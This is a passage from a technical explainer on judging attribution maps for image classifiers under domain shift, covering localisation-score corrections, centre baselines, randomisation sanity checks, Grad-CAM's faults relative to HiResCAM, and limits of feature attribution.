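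For object classifiers, the missing experiment would be a small addition to Zunino and colleagues' method. It would train a third group of networks with object masks from other images, so that each mask has a realistic size and shape but usually lies in the wrong place. If this group gained as much on the six new domains as the guided networks, the placement of the maps could not be the cause of the guided networks' gain.

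### Estimating target accuracy without labels

Teams often turn to attribution maps because they have few labelled target images and can't measure accuracy well. They can estimate accuracy more directly, most simply by averaging the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. If the network is right on 70% of the photographs to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, and similarly for other values, the average confidence equals the accuracy. But networks are often overconfident in a new domain, so the estimate is too high.

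A common refinement sets a confidence threshold using the source domain. Suppose the network classifies 90% of held-out renderings correctly, and its confidence is above 0.8 on 90% of all held-out renderings. The threshold is then 0.8. If the network's confidence exceeds it on only 55% of the photographs, the estimated accuracy in the target domain is 55%. This corrects for overconfidence in the source domain, but it still assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in both domains.

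Disagreement between two networks puts an upper bound on their average accuracy without any such assumption. If they give different answers on 30% of the photographs, at least one is wrong on each of those. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. It can be much lower, because both may make the same mistakes.

Some tasks also allow a check on the form of the answer. The reliability score that Talies and colleagues used is an example, since each image should contain exactly one crack tip. But a network that always marks a single patch in the wrong place would score 1, so the score can reveal certain failures but can't confirm success.

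None of these estimates needs a label or a mask for any target image, whereas most localisation scores need both. A person who outlines the bus in a photograph has to know that it is a bus, so the team can already check whether the network's answer is correct. Outlining also takes longer than labelling. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of about 90 minutes for marking every region in one street scene, though a single object is much quicker. Mosaic scores need labels too. Matched pairs don't need a person to provide labels or masks, but the simulator provides the correct label for the synthetic image, and the same label applies to the real image if the two match exactly. So a team that can compute a localisation score can nearly always measure accuracy on the same images. An exception is a team that gets its masks from a program that separates objects from backgrounds without naming them.

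Localisation is more useful for predicting which of two networks, equally accurate on the available images, will do better in another domain. The COCO experiment is the most relevant evidence, because the guided and unguided networks were almost equally accurate on photographs but not in the other domains. Confidence on the photographs might have predicted this difference as well, but Zunino and colleagues didn't compare the two predictors. A convincing test would require dozens of networks trained in different ways. Researchers would measure localisation and confidence in the source domain, then check which better predicts target accuracy among networks with equal source accuracy.

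## Whether a score means the same thing in two domains

When a team compares two networks on the same photographs, the objects are the same size for both. But when it compares one classifier's scores on renderings and photographs, the objects may differ in size, which can raise or lower the score even though the classifier is the same.

### Correcting for object size

Suppose the object fills 20% of the source images and 40% of the target images, and mass accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The chance level doubles, so some of this rise is automatic. The team can remove it by rescaling the score so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

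$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{area share}}{1-\text{area share}}$$

This gives (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 for the source domain and (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5 for the target domain. On this calculation, the whole rise comes from the difference in object size.

The correction assumes that a share $c$ of the relevance lies on the object because the classifier uses it, and that the rest spreads evenly over the whole image, including the object. If the object fills a share $s$ of the image, mass accuracy is then $c + (1-c)s$, and solving for $c$ gives the formula above.

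If the relevance outside the object is concentrated in one place, the correction can make the domains look different when they aren't. Suppose a classifier always puts 60% of the relevance on the bus and 40% on the road beneath it, however large the bus is. The raw score is 0.6 in both domains, but the corrected score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The two scores alone don't show whether the remaining relevance is concentrated like this. Comparing images with similarly sized objects is safer, if both domains have enough such images.

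Very large objects can also distort an average of corrected scores. If a bus fills 95% of the picture and the map scores 0.90, the corrected score is −1, and a few close-ups like this can dominate the average. It is usually better to average the scores and the area shares first, then use the average area share to correct the average score.

### Objects in the middle of the picture

Area share is the right chance level only if relevance is equally likely to land anywhere in the image. But photographers tend to put objects in the middle, and many attribution maps are also brightest there. A fixed blob in the centre of every image can therefore score well even though it contains no information about the classifier.

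*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game and included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. The baseline hit the object in 69.5% of cases on VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, but in 27.7% on COCO. On harder images, where the objects filled less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category was present, it scored 42.6% on VOC07 and 19.4% on COCO. Layer-wise relevance propagation on one of the networks scored 68.1% on VOC07, slightly below the baseline's 69.5%.

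*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar baseline, a round blob in the centre of the image, for networks that learn to locate objects from class labels alone. The table compares both baselines with class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. Box accuracy is the share of images in which a box around the map's bright region overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Pixel average precision summarises how well the map ranks object pixels above the others.

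| Dataset | Measure | Centre (%) | CAM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | Pointing game | 69.5 | 80.8 | 11.3 |
| COCO | Pointing game | 27.7 | 41.6 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet | Box accuracy | 52.5 | 63.5 | 11.0 |
| CUB (birds) | Box accuracy | 59.7 | 68.8 | 9.1 |
| OpenImages | Pixel average precision | 45.8 | 59.1 | 13.3 |

CAM's scores range over 39 points, but its lead over the centre baseline only varies between 9 and 14 points. These rows come from different measures and networks, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, most of the variation in CAM's scores seems to come from the position and size of the objects.

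The comparison between VOC07 and COCO also shows that the form of the correction matters. CAM leads the baseline by more on COCO if the team subtracts the two scores. If the team divides that lead by the room left above the baseline, as in the formula for object size, CAM gets 0.37 on VOC07 and only 0.19 on COCO. A team should therefore choose the form of the correction before it sees the results. (Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's output layer for each dataset, so this isn't a comparison of one unchanged classifier.)

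The width of the blob also matters. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's width. The blob's width affects box accuracy only because researchers try a fixed set of thresholds. If they could try every threshold, some threshold would turn any such blob into a centred box of any given size. The blob's width affects mass accuracy directly. If a square object fills the central quarter of the image, this blob scores 0.51, about twice the object's share of the image area, and a blob half as wide scores 0.91. If the object moves to a corner and still fills a quarter of the image, both blobs score 0.25.

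A better baseline doesn't require choosing a width. It scores each map against the mask of a different image from the same domain and averages the results. This average is the score that the usual positions of the maps and objects produce together. Only the part of the score above it depends on the map following the object in its own image.

### Masks, resolution and thresholds

Masks are often more accurate in one domain than in the other. Rendering software can produce exact outlines, while people or segmentation programs have to outline the objects in photographs. Suppose a map is spread evenly over a square object, but the mask is 4 pixels too narrow on every side. Mass accuracy falls from 1 to 0.73 if the object is 56 pixels wide, and to 0.86 if it is 112 pixels wide. Boxes raise the score instead, because they count background in their corners as part of the object. Zhang and colleagues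 used boxes for VOC07 and outlines for COCO, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the centre scores.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) used a program to separate leaves from backgrounds, then checked 20 masks by hand in each of three datasets. He required at least 80% of those masks in each dataset to be fully or partly acceptable before training on the masked images. A team that scores attribution maps could take the same precaution, though partly acceptable masks may be too inaccurate for small objects.

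The map's resolution limits the highest possible score, and the limit depends on object size. For example, a Grad-CAM map of 7 by 7 cells on an image 224 pixels wide might mark exactly the cells that the object touches. A square object 32 pixels wide that straddles four cells then scores at most 0.25, while one 160 pixels wide that lies half a cell off the grid scores at most 0.69. Correcting for area share leaves 0.23 and 0.38, so the smaller object still scores lower although both maps are as good as the grid allows. *FAME* (2026) finds that each cell in a deep layer responds to a much larger part of the image than the area it covers when the grid is enlarged to image size, so relevance just outside a small object may come from the object itself.

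A fixed threshold can also favour one domain. Choe and colleagues argue that the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the architecture, and that using a fixed one, usually 20% of the maximum, can create a false sense of progress. Two newer methods produced more spread-out maps than CAM, but their boxes were hardly better once each method had its own best threshold. Similarly, if a classifier's maps are flatter on photographs than on renderings, a fixed threshold keeps more of each photograph, and IoU changes even if the maps rank the pixels equally well. Average precision avoids this because it combines all thresholds. It still needs a correction for object size, since a random map's average precision is roughly the fraction of the image that the object covers.

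### Which class and which images

Some localisation scores require the classifier to predict the right class as well as locate the object. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports scores with and without this requirement for CAM on VGG16. Given the true class, CAM located 59.0% of the objects on ImageNet and 55.1% on CUB. When the classifier also had to predict the class correctly, the scores were 42.8% and 41.1%.

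Like Zunino and colleagues' count of hits, the combined score changes with accuracy even if the maps are equally good. If the maps explain the predicted class and accuracy is lower in the target domain, fewer of the maps there explain the true class.

Even a map for the true class can change while every prediction stays the same. A classifier's final step, softmax, converts class scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that the class maps of HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, can therefore all shift by the same arbitrary amount in every cell.

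For example, a classifier with only two classes might produce a map for "bus" with 6 units of relevance on the bus and 4 on the road, and a map for "truck" with 1 on the bus and 4 on the road. Removing the 4 units on the road from both maps leaves the difference between the class scores at 5, so the probabilities don't change, but mass accuracy for "bus" rises from 0.6 to 1. The proposed remedy, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts the map for a competing class, which gives 5 units on the bus and none on the road in both cases.

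Zhang and colleagues also subtract a map of the evidence against the class, which raised one network's pointing-game accuracy on the harder VOC07 images from 60.4% to 72.3%. The part of the maps that all classes share evidently affects the scores. If this shared part responds to busy backgrounds, it will lower scores on photographs more than on plain renderings, even where it doesn't affect the classifier's answers.

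Scoring only correctly classified images can reverse a comparison between two domains. In the following invented example, each domain has 50 easy images, with a large, clear object, and 50 hard ones. Within each group, correctly and incorrectly classified images have the same score.

| | Source: correct | Source: score | Target: correct | Target: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 50 of 50 | 0.70 | 45 of 50 | 0.65 |
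| Hard images | 40 of 50 | 0.40 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 |
| All images | 90 of 100 | 0.55 | 50 of 100 | 0.48 |
| Correct images only | 90 | 0.57 | 50 | 0.62 |

The maps are worse in the target domain for both easy and hard images, but the average score over correctly classified images goes up. The classifier fails on nearly all the hard target images, so easy images make up 90% of the ones it gets right. This selection can be stronger when target accuracy is lower, so the score is most misleading when the classifier does badly in the target domain, which is also when the team most needs it.

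### A baseline that suits one domain better

Methods that hide parts of an image have to fill the hidden area with something, and the same fill can be ordinary in one domain and strange in the other. A white patch blends into the white background of a rendering but looks like an odd object in a street scene.

Suppose an image has 50 patches, 10 of them on the object. Hiding an object patch lowers the classifier's output by 0.10 because the classifier loses evidence. Hiding any patch, on the object or not, lowers the output by a further 0.02 in a rendering and 0.05 in a photograph because the fill looks strange. Mass accuracy, the object patches' share of the total drop, is 1.2/2.0 = 0.60 for the rendering and 1.5/3.5 = 0.43 for the photograph, even though the classifier uses the object to the same degree in both. Correcting for object size doesn't remove the difference, because the object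 covers 20% of the area in both images.

No way of filling a hidden region is neutral. *FAME* notes that blurring a region may leave much of its information in place, because modern networks handle heavy blur well. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) instead fills hidden regions with photorealistic content. It compared this method with LIME and an earlier variant, LIME-G, using a metric that rewards maps whose relevance fits into a small crop, though a compact map isn't necessarily correct. The new fill scored best on most measures when the hidden region was 3 pixels wider than the original patch. LIME-G had only matched ordinary LIME in earlier work, so the details of the filling seem to matter.

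The choice of fill also affects metrics that judge attribution methods by removing pixels. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, ranked nine methods and three dummy maps under black, white, random and uniform fills. Only one of six faithfulness metrics gave similar rankings under all four. One metric ranked a centred Gaussian blob best on one dataset and worst on another. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measured how reliable such a metric was for remote-sensing images. When the most relevant regions were removed first, reliability was 0.64 with the mean colour as the fill, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform values. With the mean colour, removing the least relevant regions first raised reliability to 0.75.

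A team can check for this problem by hiding patches of background far from the object. If the output changes much more in one domain than in the other, the classifier may rely more on the background in that domain, or the fill used to hide the patches may be more disruptive there. Repeating the test with several fills helps separate the two explanations.

### Comparing a map with its inverse

The Quality Gap Estimate offers another way to put scores on a common footing. Researchers have often compared a map's score with that of a random map, but a single random map gives a noisy comparison and averaging many takes time. *Evaluate with the Inverse* uses the reverse of the map instead. The pixel with the highest relevance gets the lowest value, the second highest gets the second lowest, and so on. The estimate is the difference between the two scores:

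$$\text{QGE} = q(\text{map}) - q(\text{inverse map})$$

QGE is near zero for a map of average quality and positive for a better one. The 4 by 4 map used earlier has a mass accuracy of 0.50. Reversing it puts only zeros on the object, so the reversed map scores 0 and QGE is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50.

QGE can also remove the effect of object size. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the relevance is spread evenly within the object and evenly outside it. The inverse map then has a mass accuracy of 0.1 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain. QGE is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in the source domain and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the target domain, the same as the corrected scores. This works only if the object fills at most half the image. QGE doesn't correct for centre bias, because the inverse of a central blob has little relevance in the middle, where a centred object would be.

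*Evaluate with the Inverse* tests mainly whether QGE keeps maps in the original metric's order. On a small tabular dataset with ten variables, the paper checks all 3,628,800 rankings of the variables. QGE keeps 85% of pairs in the right order, and random comparisons need more than six samples to match this. For localisation, the paper uses 10,000 random maps on CMNIST, a dataset of digits, and measures agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. QGE raises τ by 0.50 for mass accuracy but only by 0.09 for rank accuracy, compared with using one random map.

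A separate test examined how reliable the metrics were when the input or the network changed. On ImageNet, QGE raised the reliability of a pixel-removal metric from 0.63 to 0.85. The reliability of mass accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.62, and that of rank accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.57. The paper describes the effect on localisation as not statistically significant. None of these experiments compared scores between two domains, so the benefit for object size has been calculated but still needs testing on real maps.

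### Maps on shifted and corrupted images

Adding noise to a source image or changing its brightness leaves the object's size, position and mask unchanged. This makes it easier to see how the image's appearance alone affects the attribution map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this design to malaria classifiers, computing the rank correlation between the maps of clean and corrupted blood smears.

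A localisation score can miss such changes. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested networks that classify disturbances in electrical signals, where the location of the disturbance is known. Making the signal 5% stronger or weaker left the average overlap with the true location unchanged. But for one group of signals, the IoU between the most relevant positions before and after was about 0.5, so roughly a third of those positions had changed. The same could happen in photographs if relevance moved from a bus's windows to its wheels.

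A change in the map isn't always a fault. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that researchers should judge the stability of attribution methods on inputs with similar outputs, not just on inputs that look alike. If fog makes a classifier switch from "bus" to "truck", a faithful map may have to change. If the map changes a lot while the output stays almost the same, the attribution method is a more likely cause, although the classifier may be using different evidence for the same answer.

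How stable the maps look also depends on the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared maps from two training stages of lung-condition classifiers. With LayerCAM, the overlap between the two stages' maps was 0.78 for InceptionV3, 0.70 for DenseNet201 and 0.52 for ResNet50V2. The networks ranked differently with other attribution methods.

An image's realism can also affect its map. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reduced the values in each map to a score and compared it with human judgements of generated images. The two correlated strongly for SmoothGrad and a variant of SHAP, but not for CAM methods. A localisation score that depends on the size of the values, such as the mean relevance on the object minus the mean elsewhere, could therefore differ between renderings and photographs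 for reasons unrelated to where the relevance falls.

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines methods that select the few image regions that best explain a classifier's answer. It pairs real, familiar datasets with related unfamiliar ones, such as two collections of bird photographs. The methods selected eyes, beaks and head patterns on familiar birds, but often selected fragments and background on unfamiliar ones. Scores based on inserting and deleting the selected regions fell by up to 40%. But these scores depend on the classifier's output, which is often less certain on unfamiliar images, so part of the fall could occur even if the maps were equally good.

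Paul's study of rice leaves is closer to the transfer check. He trained classifiers on one of three datasets and tested them on another, and the average F1 score across diseases fell from 0.72 to 0.44. For 12 predictions on new datasets, he measured how much Grad-CAM relevance lay near the image border, relative to a map with relevance spread evenly. The mean was 0.88 for the six correct predictions and 0.77 for the six incorrect ones (p = 0.46). Paul had expected the incorrect predictions to show more relevance at the border, and he concludes that Grad-CAM isn't a reliable way to diagnose domain shift with so few images.

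The sample is too small to conclude much more than that, because the scores varied so much that only a difference of about 0.34 or more would have been significant. Detecting a true difference of the size he observed would take roughly 90 predictions in each group. The border is also a poor substitute for a mask, because a leaf can extend to the edge of the picture and background can lie in the middle.

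## Whether the map shows what the classifier used

Correcting a localisation score for the object's size and position only helps if the map shows what the classifier used (premise 1). Some attribution methods highlight sharp edges and strong textures in any image, whether or not the classifier uses them. Objects tend to have both, so a map can highlight the object even when the classifier did not use it.

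A map is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A localisation score measures something close to plausibility. If a classifier recognises buses by the road, a faithful map highlights the road and gets a low score. An unfaithful map of the same classifier may highlight the bus and get a high score, which hides the shortcut the team was looking for.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

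An edge detector is a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks very similar to some attribution maps, so they tested whether attribution maps change when the classifier changes.

Their weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, first in the top layer, then also in the layer below, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. After each stage they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, keeping the trained weights in the others. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it can't show what the trained network had learned.

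For the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps for small pictures of digits and clothes with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the relevances, with their signs
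- the rank correlation between the absolute values of the relevances
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps by their means, their variances and how they vary together
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network was randomized. In the label test, Guided Backprop still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so a person looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a good explanation.

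Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input had mixed results. With Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and randomised maps stayed high. But the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both results can occur together if a map has relevances of +5 and −5 along the edges and 0 elsewhere, and randomisation only reshuffles the signs.

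The outline comes from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the collected gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. That difference doesn't depend on the network. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor and repeated the weight test on an Inception network. The SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation fell to almost half, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor to see how much of the structure comes from the image.

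Some localisation scores require non-negative relevance, so teams often take absolute values or square the map. For Integrated Gradients, this keeps the magnitudes, which barely change when the classifier's weights change, and discards the signs, which do change.

The multiplication also distorts comparisons between renderings and photographs. Suppose a rendering shows a bus on a plain white background and the team uses a white baseline. The difference between image and baseline is then zero everywhere outside the bus, so all the relevance lies on the bus and mass accuracy is 1 for any network, even a random one. In a photograph, the background differs from the baseline and can receive relevance. The score then drops, and the team may conclude that the classifier has started to use the background.

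Convolution can produce edges too. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with one convolutional layer, whose outputs pass through ReLU and are then added up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter outputs are above zero. Across a uniform area the same outputs are above zero, so the gradient is constant. At an edge that pattern changes, so the gradient changes too and the edge stands out, even if the filter is random.

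### Criticisms of the randomisation tests

A random network and a trained network may give similar maps because both maps are right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this point with MNIST, a dataset of pictures that each contain a handwritten digit and nothing else. Even a random network represents the digit in some way, since there is nothing else to represent, so a good attribution method could correctly highlight the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs often have a similar layout, with one object in the centre.

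In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over several tasks. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

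Using only the standard digit task keeps one term of this sum. For Guided Backprop, that term is close to zero, but other terms may not be.

They then designed tasks in which a random network and a trained one should differ. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks. In one, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect this. For an intact digit, Guided Backprop's map for the trained network clearly differed from its map for a random one. In another, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

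Their evidence is example maps, not similarity scores. One clear counterexample is still enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on what the network has learned, but not that they will for every image. A rendering of a single vehicle on a plain background is much like a digit, so a team should run the test on photographs that contain several objects.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the results of the weight test conflict with those of tests that hide parts of the image. Guided Backprop does badly in the weight test, but when they replaced the most relevant patches of an image with blurred copies, its maps predicted the effect on the output much better than those of the plain gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients. They attribute the conflict to two weaknesses of the weight test.

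One is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that draws a fresh random map every time would therefore get the best possible result. Plain gradients of deep networks look much like noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

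The other weakness is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers can't use it, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after they are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least five times as large, a theorem of Binder and colleagues limits how often random weights can reverse their influence. When the larger activations make a positive contribution, the smaller ones contribute more in at most about 6% of cases. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should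 then stay similar, so penalising similarity favours less faithful methods.

They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with Inception v3, Grad-CAM was as insensitive as Guided Backprop when measured by SSIM, although they count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

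The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four attribution methods on three networks that locate and name objects in photographs. They judged the changes in the maps by eye and awarded points for signs of sensitivity. All four methods got 7 points with EfficientDet-D0, but with Faster R-CNN, Guided Backprop got 1 point and Integrated Gradients got 5. Guided Backprop differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU layers, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same on that network. The study used only 15 detections, but this explanation doesn't depend on the sample.

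If a method passes the weight test, its maps depend on the network's weights and not just on the image and the architecture, but they may still put relevance in the wrong place. Grad-CAM passes, and its Focus score fell to chance level on randomised networks, yet it can still highlight regions that the classifier ignores.

A team can extend the test by computing its localisation score for a fully randomised copy of the classifier on the same photographs. If the random network's maps put 40% of the relevance on the vehicles, a score of 0.45 for the source-only model is little evidence that the model uses the vehicles.

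### Why Grad-CAM can highlight unused regions

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show how this can misplace relevance. For example, if a channel has an activation of 2 at each of two positions, and the output layer multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 0, the class score is 2 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 8, all from the first position.

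The gradients are 4 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 2, multiplies both activations by 2 and gives each position a relevance of 4. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 8 and 0, which is exactly what each position contributed to the score.

If the first position is the road and the second is the bus, the classifier relies entirely on the road, but Grad-CAM puts half of the relevance on the bus. It can also make a classifier that uses only the bus appear to use the road. Grad-CAM can get the signs wrong too. If the output layer multiplies the second activation by −2, the second position counts against the class. HiResCAM then gives the two positions relevances of 8 and −4, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives both positions a relevance of 2.

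The fault disappears if the classifier, like ResNet-18, averages each channel over all positions before its output layer. In the example, the average activation is 2, and an output weight of 4 gives the same score of 8. Each position now has a gradient of 4/2 = 2, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Both methods correctly give each position a relevance of 4, since the two positions contributed equally. Such a classifier can't use a pattern at one position and ignore the same pattern at another.

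ResNets and DenseNets average in this way, so the maps from Zunino and colleagues' guided networks, which were ResNet-50s, don't have this fault. AlexNet, the network that misclassified an aeroplane as a motorcycle, doesn't average before its output, so its Grad-CAM maps can have it. HiResCAM doesn't fully solve the problem for AlexNet. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact only for the last convolutional layer of a network with a single fully connected layer after it, and AlexNet has several.

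#### Less faithful maps with higher scores

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer with no averaging before it. HiResCAM is exact for these networks and Grad-CAM isn't, but Grad-CAM had the higher mean IoU with the outlines, 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet.

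They also showed people 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet. For 18 of the 20 classes, people more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one more focused on the object. The difference was large for aeroplanes (60% against 14%) and trains (62% against 16%), but for buses people chose HiResCAM more often. Grad-CAM seems to spread relevance over more of the object than the network used, which makes its maps look better and raises their IoU.

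Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an attribution method is faithful, because a network may actually rely on the tracks to recognise a train. They accept, however, that if a method is provably faithful, its IoU can show whether a particular network relies on the objects. This is the same reasoning as the transfer check, with a proof of premise 1. They apply it to their own networks and infer from the low IoUs that the networks make some use of the background. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because IoU is also low when a network uses only a small part of the object.

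#### Cells and pixels

The proof for HiResCAM applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer, whereas a team wants to know about the pixels of the photograph. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image assumes that each cell represents the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks preserve much of the information about location. But deep cells also respond to their surroundings, so a cell over the side of a bus may be active partly because of the road below. HiResCAM correctly marks that cell because the network uses it, but a reader of the map will attribute the cell's contribution to the bus.

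### A network that can't see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct attribution map is known with certainty. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG16, so its final convolutional layer outputs a 14 by 14 grid. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lowest nine rows of this grid to the rest of the network. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output.

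After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part. For one set they joined pieces of two photographs, and for the other they used an image generator. They measured how much of each map lies in the invisible part by

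$$\mu=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{p\in \text{invisible part}}R_p^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{p}R_p^2}}$$

A faithful map has $\mu=0$. $\mu$ isn't the share of the relevance that falls in the invisible part, because its formula uses square roots. A map that is equally bright everywhere would have $\mu=0.49$, although the invisible part is 24% of the image.

Grad-CAM had a mean of 0.23 on the joined photographs and 0.22 on the generated images. Six related methods that also use one weight per channel ranged from 0.19 to 0.56. Grad-CAM put less relevance in the invisible part than a uniform map would, but it often highlighted an animal that the network couldn't see. This happened because it uses a single weight per channel, which was also the cause in Rao and colleagues' grids of disconnected images.

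This error is worse for the transfer check than random noise because it is biased towards the object. Grad-CAM tends to mark every place where the features of the class occur, which is mostly on objects of that class. It can therefore produce high localisation scores by marking parts of an object that the network doesn't use.

HiResCAM had a $\mu$ of exactly 0 because the gradients of the disconnected cells are zero. But its maps were blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% cannot influence the answer. The other 37% can influence it through cells in the connected rows above, but gets no relevance because the cells directly over it are disconnected. If the wheels of a bus were in this band, the network could rely on them and HiResCAM would not show it.

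Blocking part of the grid with zero weights is artificial, because an ordinary VGG16 uses its whole grid to some extent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a simpler network at the start of training. This network has a single convolutional layer, and half of its output weights are set to zero. If it has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected relevance is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network can't use.

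### Classifiers tuned to give misleading maps

Someone can also train a classifier to produce misleading maps. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained networks that had already learned ImageNet, rewarding them for both correct answers and misleading maps. Some of the resulting networks produced maps that highlighted the edge of the picture whatever it showed. Others produced maps that highlighted a fire engine as the evidence for an elephant. Accuracy dropped by only about 2 percentage points, or 1 point if a correct label among the top five counts as success. The methods they fooled included Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests.

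Someone adapting a classifier in good faith is unlikely to train it to produce misleading maps, but Medina et al. and Talies et al. also rewarded networks for producing certain Grad-CAM maps. It is sensible to check such a network with a method that wasn't used in training, but this isn't always enough. When Heo et al. trained a network to mislead one method, the maps from other methods often became misleading too.

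### An impossibility result

Ordinary networks can also behave in ways that a map doesn't reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their result needs four assumptions:

1. The method is complete, meaning that the relevances add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline.
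2. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, a pixel's relevance depends only on its own function.
3. The networks under consideration are flexible enough to represent functions made of many straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size are.
4. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image is usually far enough away.

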